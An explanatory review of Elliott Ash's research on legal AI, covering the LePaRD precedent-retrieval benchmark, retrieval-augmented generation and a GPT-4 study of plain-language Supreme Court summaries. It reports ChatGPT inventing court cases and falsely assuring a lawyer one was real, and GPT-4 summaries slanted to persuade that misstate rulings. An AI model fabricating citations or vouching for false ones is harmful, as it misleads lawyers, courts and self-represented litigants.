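# Elliott Ash's research on language models for citing precedent and summarizing court opinions

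## Elliott Ash and the two legal tasks he studies

Elliott Ash is an associate professor of law, economics and data science at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland. Part of his research tests how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can find earlier court decisions that support an argument and summarize court opinions, two tasks that take up much of a lawyer's day. Ash has a doctorate in economics and a law degree, both from Columbia University, and many of his other studies measure how judges behave. One found that US federal judges ruled against regulators more often and sentenced more harshly after attending an economics course. Another looked for bias in 5 million Indian criminal cases and found almost none in the aggregate. Ash writes in *About Elliott Ash*, "Most of my work uses text as data."

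Ash built LePaRD, a dataset of passages in which US federal judges quote earlier cases, with Robert Mahari (MIT and Harvard Law School), Dominik Stammbach (then at ETH Zurich) and Alex Pentland (MIT). He studied AI-written summaries of US Supreme Court opinions with Stammbach, Aniket Kesari, Suresh Naidu and Lena Song. He and his co-authors Sultan Mehmood and Christoph Goessmann tested JudgeGPT, an AI assistant, with trial judges in Pakistan.

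### Opinions and precedent

A court that decides a case often publishes an opinion, which gives its decision and reasons. In common-law countries, where about a third of the world's people live, opinions are a source of law. Later courts follow or rely on them, and an earlier decision used in this way is called a precedent. In the United States, a common-law country, the doctrine of stare decisis (Latin for "to stand by things decided") requires federal courts to abide by past decisions, so lawyers base their arguments on what earlier courts have said. They have about 1.7 million published federal opinions to search, according to *LePaRD* (Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023).

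A precedent's weight depends on which court set it and which court is considering it. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold trials, 13 courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. A Supreme Court decision on federal law binds all the others, and a decision by a regional court of appeals binds the district courts in its region. A ruling by the district court in Massachusetts does not bind the one in Oregon, though a judge in Oregon may find its reasoning persuasive. Courts also overturn old precedents, so a lawyer has to check that a case is still "good law" before relying on it.

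Only the reasoning in an opinion that the court needed to reach its decision is binding. Lawyers call the rest obiter dicta, or dicta. Suppose a court dismisses a lawsuit because the plaintiff filed too late, and remarks in passing that a different kind of claim might have succeeded. The ruling on lateness is precedent, but the remark is dictum, so a later court is free to ignore it. Search software that looks only for similar words or topics cannot distinguish the two.

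Lawyers and judges quote single passages partly because an opinion can run to tens or hundreds of pages and settle several unrelated points, so readers can learn little from the case name alone about which part supports the argument. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), a patent case, the Supreme Court quoted one line from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) on the duty of judges "to say what the law is". The rest of *Marbury* was not relevant. A passage that judges have already quoted is also less likely to be dictum, since a judge has judged it worth relying on.

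### Models that select text and models that write it

Software can help with legal research by selecting passages that courts have already written. A ranking system scores every passage in a collection against the lawyer's argument and lists the best matches. A classifier learns a fixed set of passages during training, each with its own label, and predicts which label fits a new argument. Either may return a passage that is irrelevant or out of date, but it will be one that a court wrote.

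A generative model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, writes text one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns in its training data. Legal citations have a very regular form (two party names, a volume and page in a series of law reports, a court, and a year), so a model can produce a citation in the correct form even if the case doesn't exist. A statement or citation that a model makes up is called a hallucination. An abstractive summary, which is written as new prose, can also contain hallucinations and may attribute a holding to a court that never made it. An extractive summary copies key sentences from the source, so it can mislead only through what it includes or leaves out.

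The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which the LePaRD paper also cites. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions showing that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The research service his firm paid for had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

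According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ChatGPT first gave Schwartz a general account of the law without a single case. Schwartz then typed requests such as "show me more cases" and got descriptions of decisions that did not exist, which he cited in a filing to the court. The lawyers later admitted that ChatGPT had invented six of the opinions. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of real judges, along with a docket number and a page reference that belonged to other cases. It cited more cases that did not exist, and some real ones on points that they never discuss. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the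 main commercial legal databases.

Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He did not object to the use of reliable AI tools. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they stood by the cases even after Avianca and the court had failed to find them.

Courts have seen many such filings since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put its total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Eleven months earlier, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put it at 712. These totals count court decisions, each of which may involve many false citations. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated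 material. It therefore omits filings that nobody caught and those that a court noticed but did not mention.

The pace seems to be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, though late additions could still raise the recent figures. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. Some evidence points the other way, at least for users of free AI. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave the same hundred or so legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly worse than earlier models. Models may still have improved in 2026,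 but this result shows that newer models do not always hallucinate fewer citations.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines selection with writing. The system first searches a collection of documents, here court opinions, for passages relevant to the user's question. It then gives the question and those passages to a generative model, which writes an answer based on the passages.

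In LePaRD, Mahari and colleagues claim three advantages for this set-up in law:

- Citations are more likely to be real, because the model works from actual decisions. The search can also leave out cases that do not count in the relevant court or that a later court has overturned.
- Updating is easier. Someone adds a new decision to the collection, or removes an overturned one, whereas a model that learned its case law in training needs more training.
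- A lawyer can check the sources. The system shows which precedents it found, and the lawyer can strike out the irrelevant ones before the model writes anything. The authors connect this with proposals that lawyers should have a duty to supervise the AI they use.

These arguments rest on how RAG works, and the LePaRD experiments test only its search half. The paper predicts that RAG will reduce hallucination but not end it. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools using RAG still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The search can return the wrong passages, and even with the right ones the model can misdescribe what a court held.

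Such mistakes are harder to catch than an invented case, which a free database lookup will expose. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that only a careful reading will show that a real case fails to support the point. Software can do some of that reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5, with access to search tools, to find them. It caught every non-existent citation and 84% of the real cases cited for points they do not support. RAG makes this checking possible, but somebody still has to do it carefully to catch the subtler errors.

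### The gap between research and legal practice

By 2023, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had produced a large literature on law, though most researchers had not focused on finding precedent. Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Law and NLP*, a position paper, that much of this literature was of little use to lawyers. The same four people built LePaRD. They accept the usual explanations for the profession's slow adoption of such tools, namely aversion to risk, poor incentives and a lack of technical expertise. But they also blame researchers, who they say tend to apply standard methods to legal text instead of starting from problems that lawyers have.

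To support this, they read all 171 papers they could obtain that cited a 2020 overview of legal AI by Haoxi Zhong and colleagues. They recorded each paper's aims, starting from a list of ten categories and revising it after every 20 papers. They also classified each paper as NLP, legal or interdisciplinary, based on where it was published and where its authors worked. Only 10% were mainly interdisciplinary, and just one law review article had cited the overview. The most common aim, in 20% of the papers, was legal judgment prediction, or predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case.

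The paper makes a good objection to that task. Researchers usually take the "facts" from the court's own opinion, and judges tend to write the facts with the outcome already in mind. A model that predicts the outcome from such a text is partly relying on wording that already reflects it. The paper also argues that biased automated judgments could do serious harm, and that models trained on Supreme Court cases are of little use to most lawyers, since most disputes never get there. It accepts some uses, such as exposing bias in past decisions or settling small disputes that would otherwise never reach a judge.

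The review is a narrow base for a claim about a whole field. It begins with one paper from a computer science conference, and most people who cite such a paper will be computer scientists. A legal scholar who analyses court texts but never cites Zhong does not appear in it. The authors admit that they rely on intuition to extend the result to the field, though they can point to a broader survey by Daniel Katz and colleagues (2023), which found that classification, the family of methods that includes judgment prediction, was the most popular aim. Academic papers also reveal little about what companies build for law firms.

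Mahari had also asked senior attorneys from 17 countries, all taking a Harvard Law School course for law firm leaders, which task they would most like generative AI to make easier. Of 59 responses, 42 named reviewing and summarizing documents, 14 named billing, recording time and similar office work, and 11 named research into case law or regulation. Only two mentioned predicting outcomes. These answers fit the authors' argument, and both of Ash's tasks are among those the attorneys wanted made easier. However, the authors do not treat the group as representative, and their list of neglected problems includes retrieving single passages, a task for which they were themselves building a dataset.

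The paper is meant mainly to help people who struggle to get legal services, rather than law firm leaders. It proposes access to justice as the field's shared goal, and cites an estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with around 92% of their civil legal problems. Public defenders are overworked, and small businesses struggle to get legal services too. LePaRD gives the same motive. Lawyers spend much of their time on research and bill up to $100 for a single search, so cheaper searches might make litigation affordable for more people. The other projects share this aim, since plain summaries could help people without legal training understand a ruling, and an assistant for judges could help courts get through their cases.

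It is unclear how much lawyers' prices would fall if research were cheaper. The authors say only that the cost of research "may be partially responsible" for the gap, and they warn that efficient research can also make frivolous lawsuits easier to file. The people who most need cheap legal tools are also exposed to the tools' errors. According to Hicks, most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who were representing themselves.

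## Benchmark evidence on finding the passage a judge quoted

Searches for precedent are hard to test at scale because someone has to decide the right answer to each search, and lawyers' time is expensive. Mahari, Stammbach, Ash and Pentland avoided this problem by using passages that judges had already quoted from earlier cases. In their task, called legal passage retrieval, a system must use the text leading up to a quotation to find the quoted sentence. Their dataset, LePaRD (Legal Passage Retrieval Dataset), contains about 14 million pairs of preceding text and quoted sentence.

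### Building the dataset

The opinions come from Harvard's Case Law Access Project, which has scanned almost 7 million published US decisions. Mahari and colleagues took the 1.7 million federal ones and ran them through a program with four main steps. *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the patent case that quotes *Marbury v. Madison*, shows how it works:

1. The program looks for text in quotation marks that is longer than five words. In *Diamond* it finds the line about "the province and duty of the judicial department".
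2. It saves the text before the quotation as the context, going back up to 300 words or to the end of the previous quotation. Here the context includes the remark that "Congress, not the courts, must define the limits of patentability".
3. It lists the cases that the opinion cites. Lawyers can cite *Marbury* in at least five ways, including "1 Cranch 137" and "5 U.S. 137", so the program converts them all to one case number.
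4. It compares the quotation with every sentence of the cited cases, allowing for scanning errors and small edits such as a changed verb tense. When it finds a match, it saves the whole sentence from *Marbury* as the target passage, even though *Diamond* quotes only part of it.

The 14 million contexts correspond to 3.9 million different passages, though the paper gives 1.8 million in one place, apparently a leftover from an earlier version. Each pair of context and passage comes with the court and date of both opinions. The dataset leaves out many quotations. Some come from witnesses or documents rather than from other cases, and the program usually fails to match quotations that run over several sentences or contain an ellipsis.

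Judges quote a few passages very often and most passages rarely. The most popular passage appears in 33,439 contexts, while the median passage appears in one. The top 1% of passages receive 24% of all citations. The paper also says that 15% of passages have a single citation, but a median of one means that at least half of them do. The 15% may be a share of citations instead. In that case, 2.1 million of the 14 million citations would go to passages cited once, and those passages would make up just over half of the total. *GuRE* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same task, gives a figure of 64% from the earlier version.

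### Five ways to search

The authors tested search methods on the 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 most-cited passages, using 90% of the contexts for training, 5% for development and 5% for the final test. Their results include recall at 10, the share of test contexts for which the first ten results include the right passage.

BM25, a standard search method that needs no training, ranks passages by the words they share with the context and gives rare words more weight. On the 10,000-passage test, its recall at 10 was 26.8%.

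Ash and his coauthors also tried embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes a list for the context and one for every passage, then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the context's. A general-purpose model called SBERT did worse than BM25, with a recall of 19.8%. Fine-tuning SBERT on LePaRD to move each context's list closer to that of its own passage and further from the others raised recall to 62.1%.

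The best results came from classifiers, which score each passage's label and return the ten highest-scoring passages. A classifier learns from examples what judges tend to write before quoting each passage, without using the wording of the passage itself. The 10,000-passage set averages about 173 training examples per passage. A classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact general language model, reached 81.2%, while LEGAL-BERT, a similar model trained on legal text, reached 79.5%. The authors suspect that some of LEGAL-BERT's training text, which came from several legal systems, didn't help with US precedent.

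| Method | Recall at 1 (10,000 passages) | Recall at 10 (10,000) | Recall at 10 (20,000) | Recall at 10 (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 9.6% | 26.8% | 23.4% | 19.7% |
| SBERT embeddings | 6.1% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuned SBERT embeddings | 19.4% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 39.5% |
| LEGAL-BERT classifier | 35.7% | 79.5% | 68.7% | 48.3% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 38.0% | 81.2% | 75.0% | 65.7% |

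These 2024 results come from models that were small for their time. The models do not generate text, so they cannot make up a case as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

The best recall at 10 rose from 59% in the conference version, which Mahari and colleagues published in August 2024, to 81% in the revised paper, which used a later version of the dataset. Comparing the abstracts can give the opposite impression, because the conference abstract gives the 59% figure while the revised one gives 38%. The lower figure is recall at 1, the share of contexts for which the right passage came first. In their code repository, Mahari and colleagues direct readers to the revised paper for the current figures.

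### Why shared words help so little

BM25 is among the strongest methods in some legal search competitions because the query and the right case use the same vocabulary. The *Diamond* example shows why word matching fails in LePaRD. The context is about Congress and patents, while the *Marbury* sentence is about the duty of judges, so they share little except words like "the" and "of".

Legal phrases can also have meanings that their words do not reveal. US courts use "play in the joints" for things a state may do for religion that the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion permits but its guarantee of free exercise does not require. The phrase mentions neither religion nor the state, so a search system can learn the connection only from examples of judges making it. LePaRD is an imperfect source of examples for this phrase because the program skips quotations as short as four words.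 It picks up the phrase only when a judge quotes more of the sentence.

Classifiers can learn such connections, but only for passages labeled in their training data. Returning any other passage, however well it fits, requires more training, which BM25 and embedding systems do not need when passages are added.

### How much of the law the scores cover

The 81% recall applies to only a small part of the dataset. The 10,000 most-cited passages are about 0.26% of the 3.9 million, and they account for 1.9 million contexts, or 14% of the total. If the DistilBERT classifier were run on every context in LePaRD, it would put the right passage in its top ten for about 11% of them, because it has no labels for the other passages.

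With 50,000 passages its recall falls to 65.7%, but this larger set covers a quarter of all contexts, so the same calculation gives about 16% of them. The 50,000-passage version would therefore find the right passage more often in practice despite its lower score, though it covers only 1.3% of all passages.

Lawyers also need the least help finding frequently quoted passages. Grouping passages that appear together put two Supreme Court cases, *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* and *Celotex v. Catrett*, in a cluster of their own. Both concern summary judgment, in which a court decides a case without a full trial, and most US litigators will know them already. A search tool would be more valuable for obscure passages, where a classifier has few or no examples to learn from.

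### Checks on the data

A licensed attorney reviewed 100 randomly chosen pairs and found no errors except those introduced by scanning. In 99 of them, the context contained enough information to show that the passage was relevant. A sample of 100 could still miss an error rate of 2% or 3%, which would mean hundreds of thousands of faulty pairs in the full dataset. The attorney also saw each question together with its answer, and confirming that a passage fits is much easier than picking it out of 10,000.

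Mahari and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on case names as hints. One context that Kim and colleagues reprint consists entirely of citations. It cites *Thompson Medical v. Pfizer*, "quoting" *Mushroom Makers v. R.G. Barry*, and the target is a sentence about when a trademark is likely to confuse buyers. A model could pick the right sentence by learning which one usually follows those names, without understanding trademark law. When Mahari and colleagues removed citations from the contexts and reran the tests, the results changed only slightly. They released a citation-free version of the data.

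The trademark example also shows a problem with the scoring, because LePaRD counts only one sentence as correct for each pair. *Thompson* was quoting *Mushroom Makers*, so the same rule appears in at least two opinions, and courts often restate standard rules like this one. A system that returned another court's statement of the rule would get no credit, though a lawyer might be happy to use it, so the scores understate how well the tools work. Nested quotations can also cause the matching program to link a quotation to both earlier opinions when the words come from only one.

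The scores also look better than they should because the judge who wrote the context had already chosen the quotation and was leading up to it. In one pair from the paper, the context breaks off at "Although the notice pleading rules are", and the target is a sentence conceding that ordinary pleading rules are not meant to burden plaintiffs heavily. A lawyer who is still looking for a precedent has no half-finished sentence to search with. The same four authors criticized research on predicting judgments because judges write the facts with the outcome in mind, and LePaRD's contexts have a similar flaw.

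### Newer models on the same test

Stammbach later returned to LePaRD with Peter Henderson of Princeton University. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach (2026) took ModernBERT, a newer model of the same general type as DistilBERT, and trained it further on 8.3 million US court opinions. ModernBERT had already been trained on about 500 times as much text as the original BERT. The larger version, used as a classifier, reached a recall at 10 of 87.4% on the 10,000-passage test. Most of the improvement came from using the newer model, which scored 86.5% without the extra legal training.

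Recall at 1 rose only slightly, from 38.0% to 39.5%. One possible reason is that several passages often suit the same context, so even a very good model cannot predict which one the judge chose. If so, recall at 1 may never get close to 100%, and recall at 10 is the better measure of progress.

Embeddings from the same model showed how much depends on fine-tuning. They reached 74.8% after training on LePaRD pairs, against 10.0% without it.

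Kim and colleagues instead used a generative model to improve the search query. They trained a legal language model with 7 billion parameters to read a context and write the passage likely to come next. Their system, GuRE, then searches with the generated passage rather than the original context. This raised BM25's recall at 10 from 28.2% to 62.2% with 10,000 passages, and from 20.8% to 39.2% with 50,000. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages after seeing three examples, recall rose only to about 35%.

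The passages the trained model generated were often very close to the real ones. They scored 59 against the target passages on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. The original contexts scored 6. The model seems to have nearly memorized many of the popular passages. Mistakes in its wording do limited harm because the user sees only the real passages that the search returns.

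GuRE beat every method that Kim and colleagues compared it with, but none of those methods was a classifier. GuRE scored 62.2%, well below the 81.2% that DistilBERT had already reached on the 10,000-passage test, though the two teams drew their test examples differently.

Their paper also helps to explain why fine-tuned embeddings lag behind. These models train on batches of context-passage pairs, and for each context they treat every other passage in the batch as a wrong answer. A frequently quoted passage often appears twice in the same batch, so the model learns to push a context away from the passage it should find. As a result, these models did worse on frequently quoted passages, while GuRE did better on them.

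### Searches by public defenders

A good LePaRD score would matter more if it carried over to the searches lawyers make in practice. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, working with the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender. They built a tool that searches the office's past briefs, and experienced defenders entered 194 queries, averaging nine words each. One was "Standard for ordering passenger out of a car", and another was just "803(c)(27)", a rule number.

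The researchers fine-tuned four embedding models on LePaRD and measured recall at 5, since the tool shows five results. Fine-tuning raised recall on LePaRD itself by 12 to 23 percentage points but lowered it on the defenders' queries for all four models, by 2 to 18 points. The largest drop was from 27.4% to 9.6%.

The result shows that a team building a search tool cannot assume that a higher benchmark score means a better product. It does not show that LePaRD is useless for legal research, because the defenders' queries were different and they were searching for paragraphs in briefs, whereas LePaRD's targets are single sentences in court opinions. Training on made-up queries that closely imitated the defenders' own worked better, improving average recall.

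The team also decided against searching all state and federal case law because the tool might return decisions that were no longer good law. They cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. According to Mahari and colleagues' description of LePaRD, each row gives the court and date of the quoted opinion, which helps a developer filter out courts that do not bind the user's own, but no field records whether a later court overturned the opinion. If a judge quoted a passage in 1995, that is evidence that it was good law then, but it may have been overturned since. Commercial databases track how later courts treated a case, but Stammbach and colleagues describe detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved research problem.

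### Whether a case helps or hurts, and models that write answers

A quotation also doesn't show what the judge thought of the case. Judges may quote a precedent to follow it, to explain why it doesn't apply, or to reject an argument that relied on it. A lawyer who cites a case for a point it undermines has made a serious mistake, even if the case is real and on topic.

Gupta, Rice and O'Connor (2025) built *𝛿-Stance*, a dataset of arguments paired with case summaries, each pair labelled by whether the case strengthens or weakens the argument, and how strongly. They drew the pairs from millions of citations, using citation signals, the short phrases such as "see" or "but see" with which American judges indicate how a cited case bears on their point. Prompting commercial language models helped with judging direction, but judging strength required fine-tuning on the dataset. The meaning of some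 signals has changed over time, which can cause errors in a model trained on older opinions. A research tool could use LePaRD to find candidates and *𝛿-Stance* to sort them into support and opposition.

Many lawyers now want a written answer rather than a list of passages, but LePaRD cannot test written answers. The New Jersey office tried NotebookLM, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tool, on 100 queries and a small set of relevant briefs. Stammbach and colleagues report problems in 66% of its answers, including made-up citations. The office chose plain search instead.

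Ash also co-authored *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich that includes written answers. Three language models grade each essay answer against the professor's own, and the lowest grade counts. In a sample of 50 answers, this grade was usually closer to the average of two legal experts' grades than a third expert's grade was. GPT-5 scored highest on the essays, with 70.2 out of 100, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 52.4%, where guessing would give about 6%. Stronger models have come out since. Mistakes in the essays included flawed legal reasoning and references to legal authorities that do not exist.

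## Survey evidence on plain-language summaries of Supreme Court opinions

Before turning to GPT-4, Ash worked on extractive summaries, which copy key sentences from an opinion. *Legal Extractive Summarization of U.S. Court Opinions* (Bauer, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023) used 436,889 state and federal opinions from 1755 to 2016. Human annotators had marked key passages in each opinion for lawyers, on average about six sentences out of 86.

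The best system, MemSum, picks sentences one at a time. At each step it uses the nearby text, the whole opinion and the sentences already picked, then either adds another or stops. During training, it received a higher reward the more its choices overlapped with the annotators'. It scored 62.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 100. The next best model scored 56.0, and copying the first ten sentences scored 30.5. A US lawyer compared machine and human selections for 14 landmark Supreme Court cases without knowing which was which. The lawyer slightly preferred the human selection in ten cases and the machine's in two, and rated the other two equal.

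MemSum can still miss the main point of an opinion. Bauer and colleagues print its summary of *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* and held that the Constitution gives no right to abortion. None of the summary's eight sentences states either result, though Bauer and colleagues think the summary captures the key arguments. All eight come from the first 188 of the opinion's 915 sentences. The summary also keeps legal terms such as "heightened constitutional scrutiny", so it would be little use to someone without legal training.

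### From the syllabus to a 7th-grade summary

Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, had GPT-4 write new summaries for the general public. They argue that judges, who are less accountable to voters than legislators are, strengthen the legitimacy of their decisions by giving written reasons. This works best if the public can understand the reasons. Legal experts write summaries for the public, but these are expensive to produce and cover only the most prominent cases.

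The researchers chose 15 well-known Supreme Court decisions from 2007 to 2023, three each on abortion, affirmative action, labor, LGBT rights and police searches. GPT-4 summarized each case in three steps:

1. It cut the facts of the case, which the researchers took from the free legal website Oyez, to one or two sentences.
2. It summarized the syllabus, the official summary that the Court publishes with an opinion, in up to 2,000 words.
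3. It rewrote the combined results as at most ten short, numbered paragraphs at a 7th-grade reading level, suitable for readers of about 12 or 13.

They used the syllabus because most full opinions were too long for GPT-4, which could then handle only about 6,000 words at once, including its answer. Current models can read a whole opinion at once. The syllabus is a good substitute in some ways, since a Court attorney writes it and the Justices approve it, but it has no legal force. A note in the *Bostock v. Clayton County* syllabus says that it "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court".

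The second step often produced more than 3,000 words, despite the limit in the prompt. *CASESUMM*, a study of Supreme Court summaries by Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025), reports that syllabuses since 1980 average 731 words. Famous cases tend to have longer syllabuses, but some of the model's summaries may still have been longer than their source. The extra length could be repetition or material that the model added.

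The prompt for this step began as one sentence asking for the key arguments. The researchers then added instructions to fix problems in the output:

- **Start with what the case is about.** Syllabuses do not always make this clear.
- **Write in the third person and do not name the opinion's author.** Early summaries often said things like "Chief Justice Roberts said", and the researchers wanted readers to focus on the argument.
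- **Persuade the reader to agree with the decision.** Early summaries sometimes added counterarguments or comments on the ruling. The researchers wanted only the majority's reasoning, in a serious tone.
- **Mark legal jargon with an asterisk and define it at the end.** The prompt gave four examples: "penumbras", "incorporation", "Miranda rights" and "strict scrutiny".

The instruction to persuade is the most questionable, because a summary can explain the majority's reasons faithfully without arguing for them. GPT-4's summary of *U.S. v. Jones* includes the question of whether tracking a car by GPS without a proper warrant is an unreasonable search, followed by the answer "It's clear that it is." The first paragraph of the *Bostock* summary describes firing a man for being gay as "against Title VII", the federal law on job discrimination, although the Court had to decide that question. Ash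 and colleagues complain that existing summaries often leave out dissenting opinions, but theirs do too. The *Bostock* summary never mentions that three Justices dissented. The researchers do warn that a prompt can easily be used to slant a summary toward the prompter's views.

### Readability scores

The researchers measured the difficulty of each text with the Flesch reading ease score:

Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

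Higher scores mean easier text. Cutting the average sentence from 30 words to 15 adds about 15 points, and cutting the average word from 1.8 syllables to 1.5 adds about 25. The paper gives the first constant as 206.185, apparently a typo that would change a score by less than one point.

The syllabuses scored about 40 for readability, which is college level. GPT-4's long summaries were harder to read, at about 15, so condensing a legal text does not by itself make it easier. The final versions scored about 65, which is plain English that 13- to 15-year-olds can follow. Summaries by legal professionals on the website Justia, which the researchers used for comparison, scored about 30.

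These scores do not measure accuracy, as the paper acknowledges. "Affirmed" and "reversed" both have two syllables, so a summary that confused them would misstate the court's decision but get the same score.

### The survey experiment

In July 2023 the researchers recruited 120 people, half of them with a college degree, through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each person read summaries of five cases, one from each area of law. For each case, the survey randomly showed either the GPT-4 summary or the Justia one. Participants then named the area of law, said which way the Court had ruled (for example, for or against abortion rights), and rated the summary.

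The analysis compares people who read different summaries of the same case, and accounts for each person answering about several cases. It covers 560 of the 600 possible readings, and the paper does not explain the missing 40.

| Outcome | Effect of the GPT-4 summary | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the case | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Named the right area of law | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Named the right direction of the decision | 0.107 | 0.035 |
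| Level of detail | 0.202 | 0.038 |
| Clarity | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| Would share with a friend or relative | 0.432 | 0.091 |

In the main result, about 80% of answers about the direction of the decision were correct after a GPT-4 summary, compared with about 69% after a Justia summary, an increase of 10.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 18 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Ash and colleagues call it an "11% increase", but they mean percentage points, and the relative increase is about 15%.

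The question had only two options, so a reader who guessed at random had a 50% chance of being right. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, the 80% of GPT-4 summary readers who answered correctly were made up of 60% who knew and 20% who guessed right. The same calculation for the Justia readers gives just under 40% who knew. On this assumption, the GPT-4 summaries raised the share who knew the answer by about 21 points, twice the raw difference, but about 40% of their readers still did not know which side had won just after reading a text written for 12-year-olds.

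The summaries did not change how often participants correctly named the area of law, but 96% of answers to that question were correct anyway. Participants rated the GPT-4 summaries better on all three quality questions. The effects on clarity and sharing are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the range of the rating scales.

The gains in clarity and willingness to share were larger for people without a degree. The authors conclude from this that AI summaries "bridge the gap in comprehension". That goes further than their results, because they report effects by education only for the ratings, not for the questions that tested understanding. People without a degree may have liked the simpler text more without learning more from it than graduates did.

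### Why the GPT-4 summaries did better

The experiment cannot show that AI writes better summaries than lawyers do, because the two sets of summaries differed in much more than who wrote them. A lawyer given the same instructions as GPT-4 might have done just as well. The GPT-4 summaries had short sentences, numbered paragraphs and a glossary. Many ended with a paragraph that began "In the end" or "In conclusion" and gave the result, which is what the survey asked about. The two sets may also have differed in length, since the GPT-4 summary of *Dobbs* ran to about 600 words and the paper describes the Justia summaries only as concise.

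Ash and his coauthors call Justia a strong baseline, but its summaries were a poor match for these readers. Heddaya and colleagues considered using Justia summaries in their own study but rejected them because the summaries copied so much from the syllabuses. The Justia texts in the experiment probably weren't simple copies, since they scored 10 points lower than the syllabuses on readability. But their score of 30 is suitable for university graduates, and half the participants had no degree. Oyez, which writes for a general audience, would have been a fairer comparison.

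The instruction to persuade may also have affected the ratings. A text that gives only one side's arguments is easier to follow, so readers may call it clear. The experiment does support the more modest claim that people without legal training understand the outcome of a famous case better from a plain summary than from a professional one. AI matters mainly because it makes plain summaries cheap enough to produce for many more cases.

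### Errors in the printed summaries

To check the summaries' accuracy, the researchers relied on one legal professional who knew the cases, read every summary and was satisfied with their quality, "in particular faithfulness to the original opinion's arguments". They do not report an error count, and neither comprehension question tested accuracy.

The authors discuss what simplification leaves out. They also had GPT-4 summarize *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. The summary omits the evidence that segregation harmed children psychologically. It also omits how Chief Justice Earl Warren won a unanimous vote, partly by convincing the other Justices that they did not need to overrule *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the case that had allowed segregation. The authors note that neither point is in the syllabus, so neither was in GPT-4's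 input. They accept this loss of precision in order to make the text accessible.

Some of the 15 summaries also contain mistakes that can't be justified as simplification. The mistakes below come from an independent comparison of the paper's appendix with the Court's own texts and established law, not from the paper itself.

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a federal ban on a method of late abortion. The glossary in GPT-4's summary of the case defines four terms: penumbras, incorporation, Miranda rights and strict scrutiny. None of them appears in the summary. GPT-4 copied the four examples from the prompt and defined them as if the case had used them. It explains penumbras as the shadows "you see during an eclipse", although in constitutional law the word refers to rights that other rights imply.

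The *Carhart* summary also obscures the central dispute. The ban had an exception to save the mother's life but none to protect her health, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's statement of the question in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2006). The lower courts had struck it down partly for that reason, as the Court's syllabus in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) explains. The summary never mentions the missing exception. It says the law "makes sure that doctors can still do other types of abortions" if a woman's health is at risk, which a reader could easily mistake for a health exception.

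GPT-4's summary of *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) misstates how the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the lower courts' decisions. The Court decided three cases together, about two gay men and a transgender woman who had lost their jobs. GPT-4 wrote that "we decided to reverse the lower courts' decisions", but the Court reversed one judgment and affirmed the other two, because two of the three appeals courts had already sided with the workers. GPT-4's source text included this result, in the last lines of the syllabus. The word "we" also breaks the instruction to use the third person.

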